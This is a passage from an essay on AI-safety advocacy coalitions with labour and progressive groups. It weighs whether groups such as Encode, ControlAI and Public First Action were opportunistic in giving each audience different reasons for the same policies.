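Up to the spring of 2026, the letters in the table changed much as Leicht would have predicted, with catastrophic risk shrinking to half a sentence and then disappearing. By September, catastrophic risk was the main subject again and the demands about work were gone. This pattern mostly reflects who wrote each letter. Demand Progress and labour groups led with their own concerns, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation. The break-in at Hugging Face also gave the September signatories a new reason to write about frontier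 models.

The timing is some evidence against the union's fear. Encode had its California law, SB 53, by the end of September 2025 and could then have lost interest in state rules on hiring and housing. Instead, it signed the preemption letter that November and the workers' letter the following spring. But signing letters takes little effort, and Encode still needed allies to protect SB 53 from Congress.

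Only the California bills involved real bargaining. Both partners got less than they wanted, but the legislative record contains no evidence that either gave up the other's clause to save its own.

A deal in Congress that traded state laws for federal ones would be a harder test. At least one AI safety group joined the letter against the Great American AI Act, which proposed such a trade. But Anthropic's February announcement describes Public First Action as opposing preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". The signatories of the workers' letter wanted states to be free to exceed federal law whatever Congress enacted, so a trade that satisfied Public First Action could still anger the unions, even though the group's position was already public.

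Humans First did abandon progressives when it turned wholly conservative, though not because it had won anything.

### When is it fair to use the audience's reasons?

The usual defence is that everyone in politics gives different audiences different reasons. A woman who wants a new bus route because of climate change will tell shopkeepers that it will bring them customers. If that is true, she has not deceived them, and they can support the route without sharing her reasons. Scott Wiener's office took a similar approach when it announced SB 1047, putting supporters' different reasons in one press release, where anyone could compare them.

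Allies also use each other to advance their own goals. Astral Codex Ten thought the actors' union sounded ready to support almost any bill against AI, even one far from its members' concerns. If that is acceptable for a union, a safety group should be able to support a rule on deepfakes even though it isn't the group's main interest.

Soares objects that listeners sense a hidden reason even when the stated one is true. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, made a related point in a survey that Transformer quotes. He said outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust stated motives when those motives tend to produce the same results as "deliberate power-seeking". Being open when someone asks, as John Sherman was about extinction, partly answers these concerns.

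The defence fails if the reason given for a policy isn't true of that policy. Encode came close to giving such a reason in September, when its letter used the lessons of social media to defend SB 53. But the comparison was partly sound, and Encode had publicly stated its fear of loss of control a month earlier. Given this and Encode's history, the charge of opportunism against it is weak.

Reframing is also opportunistic if a group tells two audiences things that cannot both be sincere. The Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation were open about catastrophic risk, but they signed a workers' letter attacking the Trump administration while they were courting Republicans. Conservative allies have more reason to complain about this than progressive ones. ControlAI's deepfakes campaign is harder to excuse, at least by Alfour's own standard, if the group did not make its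 fear of extinction abundantly clear to the people it recruited. He says it also talked about extinction at the time, and it has since stopped running such campaigns.

The charge of opportunism fits Public First Action best. Its Democratic super PAC has "Jobs" in its name. Anthropic's announcement mentions promoting job growth and protecting children, but neither is among its four listed policy priorities: transparency from frontier developers, a federal framework, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July, the month of Anthropic's second gift, the nonprofit also launched a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

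Working with both parties is reasonable for a bipartisan group, and Carson has publicly listed "humanity" among the things at risk, alongside children and jobs. But a Democrat in Texas could not have learned from the Allred advertisement that the same nonprofit was also paying for a Republican's advertising, that most of its donors could stay anonymous, or that the subject was AI.
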